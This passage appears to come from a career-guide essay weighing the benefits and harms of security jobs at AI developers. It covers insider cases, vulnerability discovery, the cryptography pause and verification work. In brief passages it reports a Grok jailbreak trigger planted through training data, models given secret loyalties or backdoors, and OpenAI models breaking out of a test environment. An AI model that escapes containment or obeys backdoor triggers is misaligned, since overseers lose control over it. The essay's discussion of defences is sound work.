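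Other weaknesses matter especially to security staff. The law doesn't protect contractors, whom developers often hire to look for flaws by attacking their systems. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliating. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in about ten minutes, though a lawsuit by the employee could cost the company more.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. An employee may use it in good faith, but LawAI notes that without reasonable cause for their belief, they have no claim under this part of the law if the employer identifies and punishes them. Their protection then depends on staying anonymous, and so on the people who run the reporting system and its logs, who are often security staff.

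Federal law gives less protection to whistleblowers at private companies. Sayidali and colleagues favour the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that would protect reports of any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. A similar amendment to the annual defence bill would also cover contractors. Both were still proposals in August 2026. Neither would make retaliation easy to prove. In January OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, and the company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections. Colleagues who can't tell why she was dismissed may keep their own objections to themselves.

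### What if the thief is a dictatorship?

The usual answer to worries about entrenchment is that theft can concentrate power too. If an authoritarian government steals a model, it can remove the safeguards and use the model to watch its citizens, find dissidents and replace officials who might disobey.

A theft by such a state spreads power between countries while concentrating it within one of them. A second copy in Beijing might stop an American company or president from dominating the world, but it would do little for Americans who fear their own government and might greatly harm Chinese citizens who fear theirs. Davidson and Hadshar mention that a very large American lead could itself let the United States dominate, but they give this little weight because it depends on so many conditions. They find it hard to choose between a world in which the United States is more likely to beat China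 and one in which it is less likely to become a dictatorship.

A dictatorship that can download open-weight models would gain very little by stealing last year's closed model, but it might gain a lot by stealing an internal model of the kind Mills describes. The argument for guarding weights is therefore strongest for the same models that raise the greatest concern about exclusive access at home.

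Theft is a poor way to limit an American company's power, because the thief chooses who benefits and no court or voter can attach conditions. Selling access, sharing older weights and letting auditors inspect internal models would spread power with less danger, and none of these requires weak security. But security staff can't make a company do these things, and a company that is safe from theft may feel no pressure to do them.

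## Do these jobs spread the skills of attack?

A security engineer who can work out how a thief would reach a developer's model weights could also help the thief. Security jobs at AI developers could protect the employer while making everyone else less safe if they train more people to attack computers, or produce hacking tools and discoveries that leak.

The jobs that need the most skill in attack are red teaming, vulnerability research (looking for unknown flaws in software) and testing how well new AI models can hack. Detection engineers must recognise attacks but seldom carry them out. Staff who manage logins, check hardware suppliers or prepare for audits can mostly do without attack skills.

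A commenter on Zabel and Muehlhauser's 2019 article urged newcomers to get red-team experience because "there is no substitute for actually learning how to attack a system". The commenter also valued experience of real attacks and of getting non-technical colleagues to accept new rules. Bloomfield prefers defensive jobs as a starting point because they give a broader view of what an organisation has to protect and how hard protections are to put in place. Offensive jobs exist mainly at very large organisations and at firms that test other companies' defences, where employees often can't choose their clients.

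A developer needs both kinds of experience. Nobody can be confident that an isolated weight store works until a skilled attacker has tested it. Chaver thinks organisations that design new protections need testers who can attack as well as a state can. But she doesn't make red-teaming AI or testing its hacking ability a top priority, because both already attract plenty of money and people.

These jobs could cause harm if an employee later sold or misused their attack skills, if a tool or discovery leaked, or if the team's tests and training exercises made the company's own models better at attack.

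### Security professionals who changed sides

Peter Williams was an executive at Trenchant, which CyberScoop describes as a specialised unit of the defence contractor L3Harris. Over three years he stole eight components of exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. His employer meant to sell them only to the US government and its allies, but Williams sold them to a Russian broker that advertises the Russian government as a customer. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. A prosecutor said the tools would have given Russia access to millions of devices. His lawyer said he had sold only those he thought "least likely to create harm", Kim Zetter reported in *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*.

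The second case began legally in 2009, when the United Arab Emirates contracted CyberPoint, an American company with a US licence, to help run its cyber programmes. CyberPoint employed more than a dozen former American intelligence staff on what became Project Raven. *Prosecuting Project Raven* (Van Grack and Folio, 2021) recounts that outsiders were told the project was for defence against terrorism, while new employees learned in a further briefing that its real purpose was offensive. The team first spied on members of Islamic State, then on other opponents of the Emirati government, including reporters and human rights activists.

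In late 2015 an Emirati company took over the project. Some of the Americans left, but several stayed. US prosecutors later charged three of them with hacking and with providing military services without a licence. The prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after three years if the men met certain conditions, including paying a total of $1.685 million, according to Fox Business' *Ex-US intelligence operatives in UAE hacking case to cooperate with FBI*.

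The attackers in the third case had jobs helping victims. In 2023 Ryan Goldberg, Kevin Martin and Angelo Martino, who all worked in cybersecurity, attacked American businesses with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A gang called BlackCat supplied the software in return for a fifth of the proceeds. One victim paid about $1.2 million. Goldberg and Martin each received four years in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*. Martino, a professional ransom negotiator, also sold BlackCat the confidential negotiating positions of his employer's clients. In July 2026 he received 70 months in prison, according to the department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*.

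Project Raven was the only one of these cases in which attack skill was the main thing sold. Williams's contracts included payment for later support, so the broker was buying some of his expertise, but he could offer the tools only because he had access to them. Martino needed no hacking skill to pass on what his clients had told him. Avoiding red-team jobs would therefore do little to prevent betrayals like his.

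#### How common would misuse have to be?

None of these people worked for an AI developer, so their cases don't show how often security staff at AI developers misuse their skills. They don't show a rate for the wider industry either, because they leave out everyone with the same skills who did nothing wrong and anyone who misused them without being caught. In 2021 the CIA warned of "an uptick" in former officers disclosing sensitive information, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *3 former U.S. officials charged in United Arab Emirates hacking scheme*, but an increase doesn't show how common such disclosures are.

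The earlier invented example can still show how high the rate would have to be to matter. In it, a security employee did 0.5 units of good by preventing theft. Suppose an employee who went bad would do 10 units of harm. A one-in-a-thousand chance of that is an expected harm of 0.01 units, or a fiftieth of the benefit. The chance would have to reach 5% to cancel the benefit.

A figure of 5% seems high for a crime that a person has to think up and carry out alone. Project Raven was different, because the employer asked for the hacking and several team members went along with it. The proportion of staff who will attack innocent people probably depends heavily on whether their employer tells them to and says it is legal. An applicant who distrusts a developer therefore has more reason to worry about whom the company, or a government it works for, might ask its staff to hack than about future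 colleagues turning to crime.

The calculation also assumes that the job creates the skill. Anthropic and OpenAI ask for five to eight years' experience in the posts described earlier, so their recruits usually know a good deal about attacks already. If the company would otherwise have hired someone else, the effect on risk depends on the difference between the two people. Suppose the applicant has a 0.05% chance of misusing the position, the next candidate has a 0.1% chance, and there is a 90% chance that the company would fill the post without the applicant. Hiring the applicant then changes the chance of misuse by 0.05% − 0.9 × 0.1% = −0.04%. An unusually trustworthy recruit therefore makes misuse less likely, but applicants may misjudge whether this describes them, since most people probably think they are unusually trustworthy.

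### When finding flaws is faster than fixing them

Anthropic's Mythos model shows how a developer can accumulate dangerous discoveries. Before the model's public release, partners including Apple, Google and Microsoft used it to repair software through a programme called Project Glasswing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

By 22 May, about 50 partners had together found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version. Mythos also helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. Anthropic has an interest in making its model look powerful and useful, but Mozilla's repairs benefit anyone who uses Firefox.

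Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Volunteers maintain many of them. The table shows what happened to the flaws that Mythos rated as serious.

| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos reported a serious flaw | 6,202 |
| People checked the report | 1,752 |
| The flaw was real | 1,587 |
| The flaw was real and serious | 1,094 |
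| Anthropic told the software's maintainers | about 530 |
| The maintainers had fixed it, as far as Anthropic knew | 75 |

(The 530 include some flaws that Anthropic reported unchecked at the maintainers' request.)

Maintainers had therefore yet to fix about 455 of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported, and Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Together, that makes nearly 1,300 known weaknesses in widely used software, though Anthropic thought its count of repairs was probably too low. A list of them would be very useful to a thief and, unlike a model's weights, small enough to copy in seconds. A cap on outgoing traffic would hardly protect it, but strict limits on who can open it might.

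The flaws existed before Mythos found them, and attackers might have found some anyway. Suppose attackers would discover 100 out of 1,000 flaws within a year on their own. If a developer finds all 1,000 first and maintainers fix them in time, the search protects the public from those 100. If the list leaks before anyone fixes anything, attackers get all 1,000. So the search reduces the expected number of flaws attackers can use as long as the chance of a leak is below 10%. If maintainers can fix only half of the flaws in time, the limit falls to about 5%.

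The value of finding flaws depends on how well the developer guards its list of them and how fast people can fix them. Anthropic reported that a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average and that several maintainers were already overwhelmed. Some had asked it to send reports more slowly. *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes the company's plan to shift its support from finding flaws towards disclosing and fixing them. An additional employee who checks reports or writes repairs would shorten the queue of unfixed flaws, while one who only finds flaws would mostly add to it.

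#### The dispute over cryptography

Flaws are harder to repair when they are in the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards for resisting quantum computers, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the details, and would not publish their methods.

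By then, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government, had asked the companies to stop looking. Two people quoted in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) said that the NSA made the same request to Google and that all three companies paused. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that it is unclear whether all three did. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause.

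Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The NSA is also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and demand the first look at important findings. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the government was right to make such decisions.

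Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign AI companies could do the research that American companies could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. The joint statement also cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A person quoted by Geo News said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, at a time when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those figures are right, the pause has taken up about two-thirds of that lead.

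Soghoian is probably right that American companies can't keep such discoveries to themselves for long, but a short delay could still be useful. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their systems to the newer cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Many other organisations will presumably take longer. If a thief gets the details in December, three months before a Chinese model would have found them, the thief gains three months in which most systems are still vulnerable.

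This is a reason to guard the weaknesses researchers have already found. It is a weaker reason to stop looking for others, because defenders can't prepare for a weakness they don't know about. Even announcing the weaknesses showed rivals that this kind of search can succeed. But a first public warning, which the NSA and American technology companies issued on 2 December, also prompted Google and Mozilla to speed up their move to stronger encryption.

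A security employee who restricts access to these findings therefore does some good whether or not the pause was wise. An employee who searches for new weaknesses takes a larger risk. But one person's refusal to search might change little, since two companies separately found new weaknesses, though they haven't revealed whether they found the same ones.

### Do security tests teach models to attack?

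*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* says that Anthropic didn't train Mythos on security tasks, and that its ability to find and exploit flaws came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. If that is right, Mythos could have become very good at hacking even if Anthropic's security staff had refused to write exercises for it, and the engineers who made it better at programming contributed more to the danger than the security staff did.

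Deliberate training on attacks could still make a model more dangerous. Reinforcement learning works well on tasks where a computer can check the result, and a good automated test of hacking ability is made of such tasks. A company can use the test to measure how dangerous its model is, or train the model on similar tasks and make it better at hacking.

Once such a test is published, other developers can use it too. Anthropic supported the development of ExploitBench and a similar test called ExploitGym so that researchers could track how well models exploit flaws. Z.ai has since run ExploitBench on its open-weight model GLM-5.3. Even without training on a public test, a developer that wants to improve a model's hacking ability can use it to find where the model is weak.

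Without tests, however, a developer can't know when to hold a model back. Anthropic delayed Mythos because it knew what the model could do. Testing also revealed the cryptographic weaknesses. If a developer stopped testing, its model would still have the same abilities, but customers or thieves might discover them first.

Security staff can also make a model less useful to attackers. Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening the safeguards that stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Safeguards can get in the way of legitimate work, so Anthropic lets approved security professionals use its models without some of these restrictions. Someone has to decide who qualifies, and a check of employment alone might not have excluded Goldberg and Martin, who did work in cybersecurity.

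### What can a person add that a model can't?

Anthropic warned in May that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos. If one of them released such a model without strong safeguards, almost anyone could exploit flawed software much more cheaply. GLM-5.3 has already built working attacks on Firefox for roughly $1,000 each. A criminal who can get an attack at that price has less reason to recruit a former red-team member. Each additional person trained to attack therefore probably adds less danger than in 2019, when the commenter recommended red-team experience.

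The opposite could be true of the best experts. Someone who knows which systems are worth attacking could direct hundreds of copies of a model and do far more damage than they could alone. There is little evidence yet about how much a leading expert adds to a model like Mythos. People who checked the flaws it had rated serious agreed with only 62% of those ratings. But such checking helps defenders more than attackers, who need only one flaw that works and can find out by trying it.

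A model also can't easily supply inside knowledge of a particular company. A former member of a developer's red team may know which alarms nobody watches, which supplier has too much access and which repairs managers have postponed. This knowledge loses value as the company fixes its weaknesses, but if managers ignore the red team's findings, it remains useful to a thief for years after the employee leaves.

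## Which security jobs are least likely to backfire?

Screening training data and searching colleagues' downloads are both security work, but they could do harm in quite different ways. The table compares six jobs. The ratings are judgements that rank the jobs only against each other, and they leave out how much good each job does.

| Job | Racing | Release of a brake | Entrenchment | Spread of attack skills |
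|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security at a developer | Medium: coming first is worth more if rivals can't copy the model | Medium: some company policies make models wait for it | Medium: the company keeps sole use of its best model | Low: most of the work is isolation and access control |
| Integrity, including protection against secret loyalties | Low: a rival has no new reason to hurry | Medium: managers may release a model sooner if they trust it | Low: good controls bind executives too | Medium: researchers build disloyal models to test defences |
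| Insider-threat investigation | Medium: techniques spread to rivals more slowly | Low: a release seldom waits for it | High: the same tools can expose a whistleblower | Low: staff recognise misuse but rarely practise it |
| Red-teaming | Medium: repairs make the model harder to copy | Medium: a passed test can clear a release | Low: findings can embarrass managers | High: staff practise attacks and know of unrepaired flaws |
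| Hardware security at a developer | High: it helps bring new computing power into use | High: machines can't start work until they pass | Medium: the largest data centres benefit most | Low: few of the skills help an outside attacker |
| Verification at an outside organisation | Low: rivals can check that nobody is cheating | Low: it could make a pause easier to agree | Medium: a government could misuse the monitoring | Low: published methods may still help cheats |

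The two hardware jobs use similar skills but have very different ratings. According to OpenAI's advertisement for its host-assurance job, the engineer's systems will "sit on the critical path" of the company's infrastructure investments and shape how it brings large amounts of computing power online. Someone who does this well helps OpenAI train larger models sooner. The other job, which the *Opportunities Board* has listed, is at Lucid Computing, where the engineer designs ways to verify what AI chips are computing.

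Among the jobs inside a developer, integrity work looks safest, because hardly anyone except the attacker gains from a tampered model. Banerjee and Aarne report that more than 60% of US federal employees use AI daily, so a tampered model could do damage well beyond the developer. Banerjee describes an accidental case in which Grok 4's training data included posts from X full of prompts by Pliny the Liberator, a researcher who publishes jailbreaks. Typing "!Pliny" was then enough to remove the model's safeguards.

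Deliberate tampering could be much harder to notice. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, researchers can already give open-weight models secret loyalties that auditors don't find by querying them. Banerjee points out that integrity has no equivalent of RAND's report on weight security, so an engineer may have to devise the standard as well as meet it. One of his priorities is making training data tamper-proof. A developer that trusted its data could run all of it through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour, which might reveal both a backdoor and its trigger phrase.

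This research carries a risk of its own because building a convincing model with a secret loyalty also demonstrates how to make one. In a discussion of Forethought's research agenda, one co-author called such prototypes "arguably necessary" and thought researchers could build them responsibly.

### What an investigator might have to investigate

Two cases at OpenAI in October 2026 show why insider-threat work is hard to rate. On 13 October the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer charged with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). A court filing says he also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. If the charges are true, an insider-threat team should stop this kind of spying.

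Four days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed firing three safety researchers, saying an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that one of them, Tomek Korbak, was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Another, Mikita Balesni, believes the company fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests. OpenAI denies this but hasn't explained the alleged rule-breaking in detail.

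Outsiders can't tell who is right. An investigator inside the company might know, but might see only the evidence a manager asked for. The job is less likely to backfire if the investigator can take a case to the board when the suspect has recently criticised management.

Some investigation jobs have little to do with AI risk. OpenAI's *Secure Manufacturing and Stealth Investigator* would look into suspected leaks about unreleased products and prototypes. That work mostly protects the company's product launches, though it also includes stopping theft and tampering in the hardware supply chain.

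### What the shortlist calls neglected

Chaver's shortlist ranks problems mainly by how few people work on them. She estimated how many people had contributed to each one, counting part-time contributors the same as full-time ones.

| Problem | Estimated contributors | On the shortlist? |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting weights and techniques from theft | 30–40 | Yes |
| Protecting models from tampering | 30–50 | Yes |
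| Verifying what computers are doing | 20–30 | Yes |
| Using AI workers that may be untrustworthy | 5–15 | Yes |
| Controlling who can use dangerous abilities | 2–10 | Yes |
| Preventing and catching models that run without permission | 1–5 | Yes |
| Red-teaming AI | 200 | No |
| Testing AI's hacking ability | 70–80 | No |
| Securing critical infrastructure | 150–200 | No |

(Chaver treats theft and tampering as one problem, which makes five in all.)

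She thinks work on containing AI systems that act against their owners is neglected because many policymakers don't yet take the problem seriously, and she expects few people outside the AI safety community to work on it. Work on AI-assisted hacking gets the most mainstream attention, and she expects the US government and OpenAI to put more money into it. She considers red-teaming and tests of a model's hacking ability important but leaves them off the list because they too are better resourced.

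One more person adds at least a fifth to a field of five but only half a percent to a field of 200. That is a good reason to look at the smaller fields first, though it doesn't show that a newcomer could make progress in them. Chaver calls her investigation relatively shallow, and counts like these go out of date quickly. Since OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, containment has probably attracted many more people than she found.

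Neglected work can still have harmful side effects. Chaver lists concentration of power and a preemptive strike (an attack on a rival's AI project before it succeeds) among the possible harms of better security, and considers these objections reasonable. Weight security is on her shortlist despite its three medium ratings here. Integrity and verification are better choices for someone who wants neglected work that is unlikely to backfire.

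### Who is the employer?

Protecting model weights does the most good at a developer that would use a secure lead to check its models. But 80,000 Hours warns that all leading developers face the same commercial pressure, which makes them behave more alike. It advises applicants to judge a company by costly actions, such as large investments in safety, more than by its statements or its employees' opinions.

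At a reckless developer, preventing theft and tampering still protects outsiders, but it is less likely to gain time for caution. The developer may also limit what its security staff can do. Five people familiar with OpenAI told AsiaOne's reporters that staff had warned its leaders about weak security since before ChatGPT. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection.

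In August a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work, one of the sources said. No single recruit could have matched that. If a company has ignored its security staff for years, an applicant should ask what would make it listen now.

A government institute, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation or the UK's AI Security Institute, has no model to sell and can examine several companies' systems, so it does little to help one developer beat the others. It usually pays less than the companies, and its staff may lose influence when an election changes the government's priorities. Staff also can't be sure how officials will use their findings, as Anthropic's dispute with the Commerce Department showed.

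Independent bodies can publish designs for everyone. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues adds its requirements to a US government catalogue of security controls, so that organisations already using the catalogue can adopt them more easily. But the SL5 Task Force isn't neutral between countries. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes its mission as giving "U.S. AI Labs" the option of SL5. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, which should make it more practical but also gives the largest companies influence over the standard.

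#### Does published security help reckless developers equally?

Publishing security designs might improve security more at reckless companies than at cautious ones. Suppose a protection costs $300 million to develop and install, and a cautious company is willing to pay $500 million for it but a reckless one only $100 million. If an independent body publishes a design that cuts the cost to $80 million, the cautious company saves $220 million but is no safer, because it would have bought the protection anyway. The reckless company now installs the protection, which it would not have done at the original price.

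Whether that is good depends on what the design protects against. A better way to detect poisoned data protects the reckless company's customers, and few people would want to withhold it. More secure storage for model weights prevents theft, but it may also give the company more reason to race. Someone publishing designs can therefore reduce the risk by starting with those that protect data and models from tampering.

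Anyone can read a design for an isolated data centre, but few companies have the money to build one and benefit from it. An authoritarian government could build one and use it to protect its own models from foreign spies.

A security engineer can choose whom to protect by joining one company and keeping the work private, but the company can change. Its chief executive may leave, or the government may take control of who can use its models. The engineer can resign, but the systems they built will keep protecting the company. Engineers who publish their work can't choose whom it protects, but they depend less on one company's character. Consultants are somewhere in between, since they can turn down a client but usually can't control what the client does with their work.

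### Money, secrecy and changed views

Developers pay part of each salary in company shares, which usually vest, or become the employee's property, over several years. An engineer who receives $800,000 in shares that vest evenly over four years would lose $500,000 by resigning after 18 months. A long pause in development might also reduce the value of the $300,000 in shares that had already vested. An engineer deciding whether a system is safe enough for training to continue therefore has a financial interest in the answer.

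80,000 Hours reports that some people stay in jobs longer than they think they should because of the pay, and calls this "golden handcuffs". It also warns that governments and independent evaluators may hesitate to hire someone who still has a financial stake in a developer. An applicant who hopes to work for a government or evaluator later should find out how soon they could sell any shares in the developer.

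Stronger security also brings stricter conditions for staff. Under the SL5 draft, everyone would complete a background form modelled on the one for US security clearances. Staff at the middle level of access would report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those at the next level would also give notice of travel, and the people who guard the weights would also face restrictions after leaving. These terms are reasonable for people a foreign state might bribe or threaten, but they could stop a weight-security engineer from helping a verification project at weekends or joining one later.

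A promise not to criticise the company has no such justification. OpenAI's old agreements also stopped former employees from mentioning that the agreements existed, according to 80,000 Hours. So if an applicant asks former staff about their exit terms and hears nothing alarming, those staff may still be bound by a similar agreement.

Some people whom 80,000 Hours consulted warned against these jobs because colleagues might change a newcomer's views through social influence as well as good arguments. 80,000 Hours doubts that most people would reverse their views completely, but recommends keeping friends and professional contacts outside the company. It would also help to write down, before starting, what would justify resigning, and to give a copy to a friend who will ask about it a year later.

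### One engineer, two offers

An engineer who has spent ten years securing servers for a large cloud provider might have to choose between a developer offering $450,000 a year to join the team that protects its model weights and a small non-profit offering $175,000 to work on verification. The first figure falls within Anthropic's advertised range for a senior engineer. The second is the middle of the range in Atlas Computing's *Formal Verification and AI Research Lead*, an advertisement for a different but similarly specialised job.

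The non-profit wants to check whether chips that supposedly serve customers are secretly training a new model. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) studies a way to do this by measuring the electric current flowing into a chip. Its measurements come from an Nvidia chip fitted with sensors by Amodo Design, a small engineering company. A related public dataset includes periods of training hidden in what the operator declared as ordinary service.

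In the invented units used earlier, the job at the AI developer prevents 0.5 units of harm from theft, while its side effects cause 0.1 units of harm on a favourable view and 0.6 on an unfavourable one. The company could probably hire someone almost as good, so the engineer adds only 28% of the job's net value, as in the earlier example.

The non-profit has more trouble hiring. It has a 40% chance of finding someone else, who would be 80% as effective, so the engineer adds 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 68% of the post's impact. The work in this post is worth 4 units if rival countries adopt the project's methods, which has a 10% chance on the favourable view and a 1% chance on the unfavourable one. The estimate also includes 0.02 units of harm from the project, because *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that such research could guide people who want to evade the rules, and that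 others could misuse the methods.

| View | Developer | Verification project |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.28 × (0.5 − 0.1) = +0.11 | 0.68 × (0.4 − 0.02) = +0.26 |
| Unfavourable | 0.28 × (0.5 − 0.6) = −0.03 | 0.68 × (0.04 − 0.02) = +0.01 |

On the unfavourable view, the developer's job does slight harm, so the verification project is better even though it will probably achieve almost nothing. On the favourable view, verification is better only if its chance of adoption is above about 5%. That threshold rises to about 9% if the developer would otherwise leave the post empty half the time, because the engineer's value there is then +0.24.

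Nobody has a good estimate of that chance. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September to create a channel for handling AI incidents, which is far short of inspecting each other's chips. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification could widen the scope for cooperation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that inspectors could already monitor power use, but the mechanisms most needed for a treaty, such as meters built into chips, still require research.

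The engineer could narrow the gap by donating part of their salary from the developer to the non-profit. A donation of $100,000 a year would cover more than half of another engineer's pay. But money doesn't help much if the non-profit can't find a qualified person, and Chaver thinks experienced people are the main shortage.

The engineer might also spend two years at the developer first. Chaver says outside organisations need feedback or expertise from AI companies to make their designs usable, so the experience would be valuable. But the plan fails if unvested shares or post-employment restrictions keep the engineer there.

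With these numbers, this engineer should probably take the verification job, unless the developer has searched for months without finding anyone suitable. An engineer skilled in managing logins might reasonably choose the developer, since they would add less to a project about chips.

### Before accepting

Some questions are easier to ask before signing a contract than afterwards:

- Which asset will I protect, and can a manager move me to other work without my agreement? 80,000 Hours has heard of companies steering applicants for risk-reducing jobs towards different ones.
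- How long has the post been open, and what will happen if I decline?
- Do the controls apply to the chief executive, and who outside management can read the logs?
- What may I publish or share with other developers?
- May I see every agreement that I would have to sign now or on leaving?
- When can I sell my shares, and would I lose any of them by criticising the company?
- If I investigate a colleague who has accused my manager, to whom do I report?

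A company may have good reasons not to describe its defences to an applicant. It has no good reason to hide the exit agreement.

### When to leave

An employee should refuse at once to certify a system that fails its tests, to look for a pretext for acting against a critic, or to attack outsiders who haven't agreed to a test. If the employer insists, the employee should resign and consider reporting the demand to someone outside the company.

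Other signs matter if they persist after the engineer complains. A job guarding weights may gradually shift to catching people who leak product plans. Executives may get exemptions that nobody else could, or the developer may leave the easiest way to steal the model open for a year because closing it would inconvenience researchers. The engineer may also find that they can no longer justify the job without mentioning the salary.

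Resigning probably won't change the company. 80,000 Hours thinks protests and resignations often make no difference and can backfire, and a less careful person may take over the work. An employee who is still winning some arguments may do more good by staying. But someone with enough savings to leave can press those arguments harder, so it makes sense to save early and keep the money in something other than the employer's shares.
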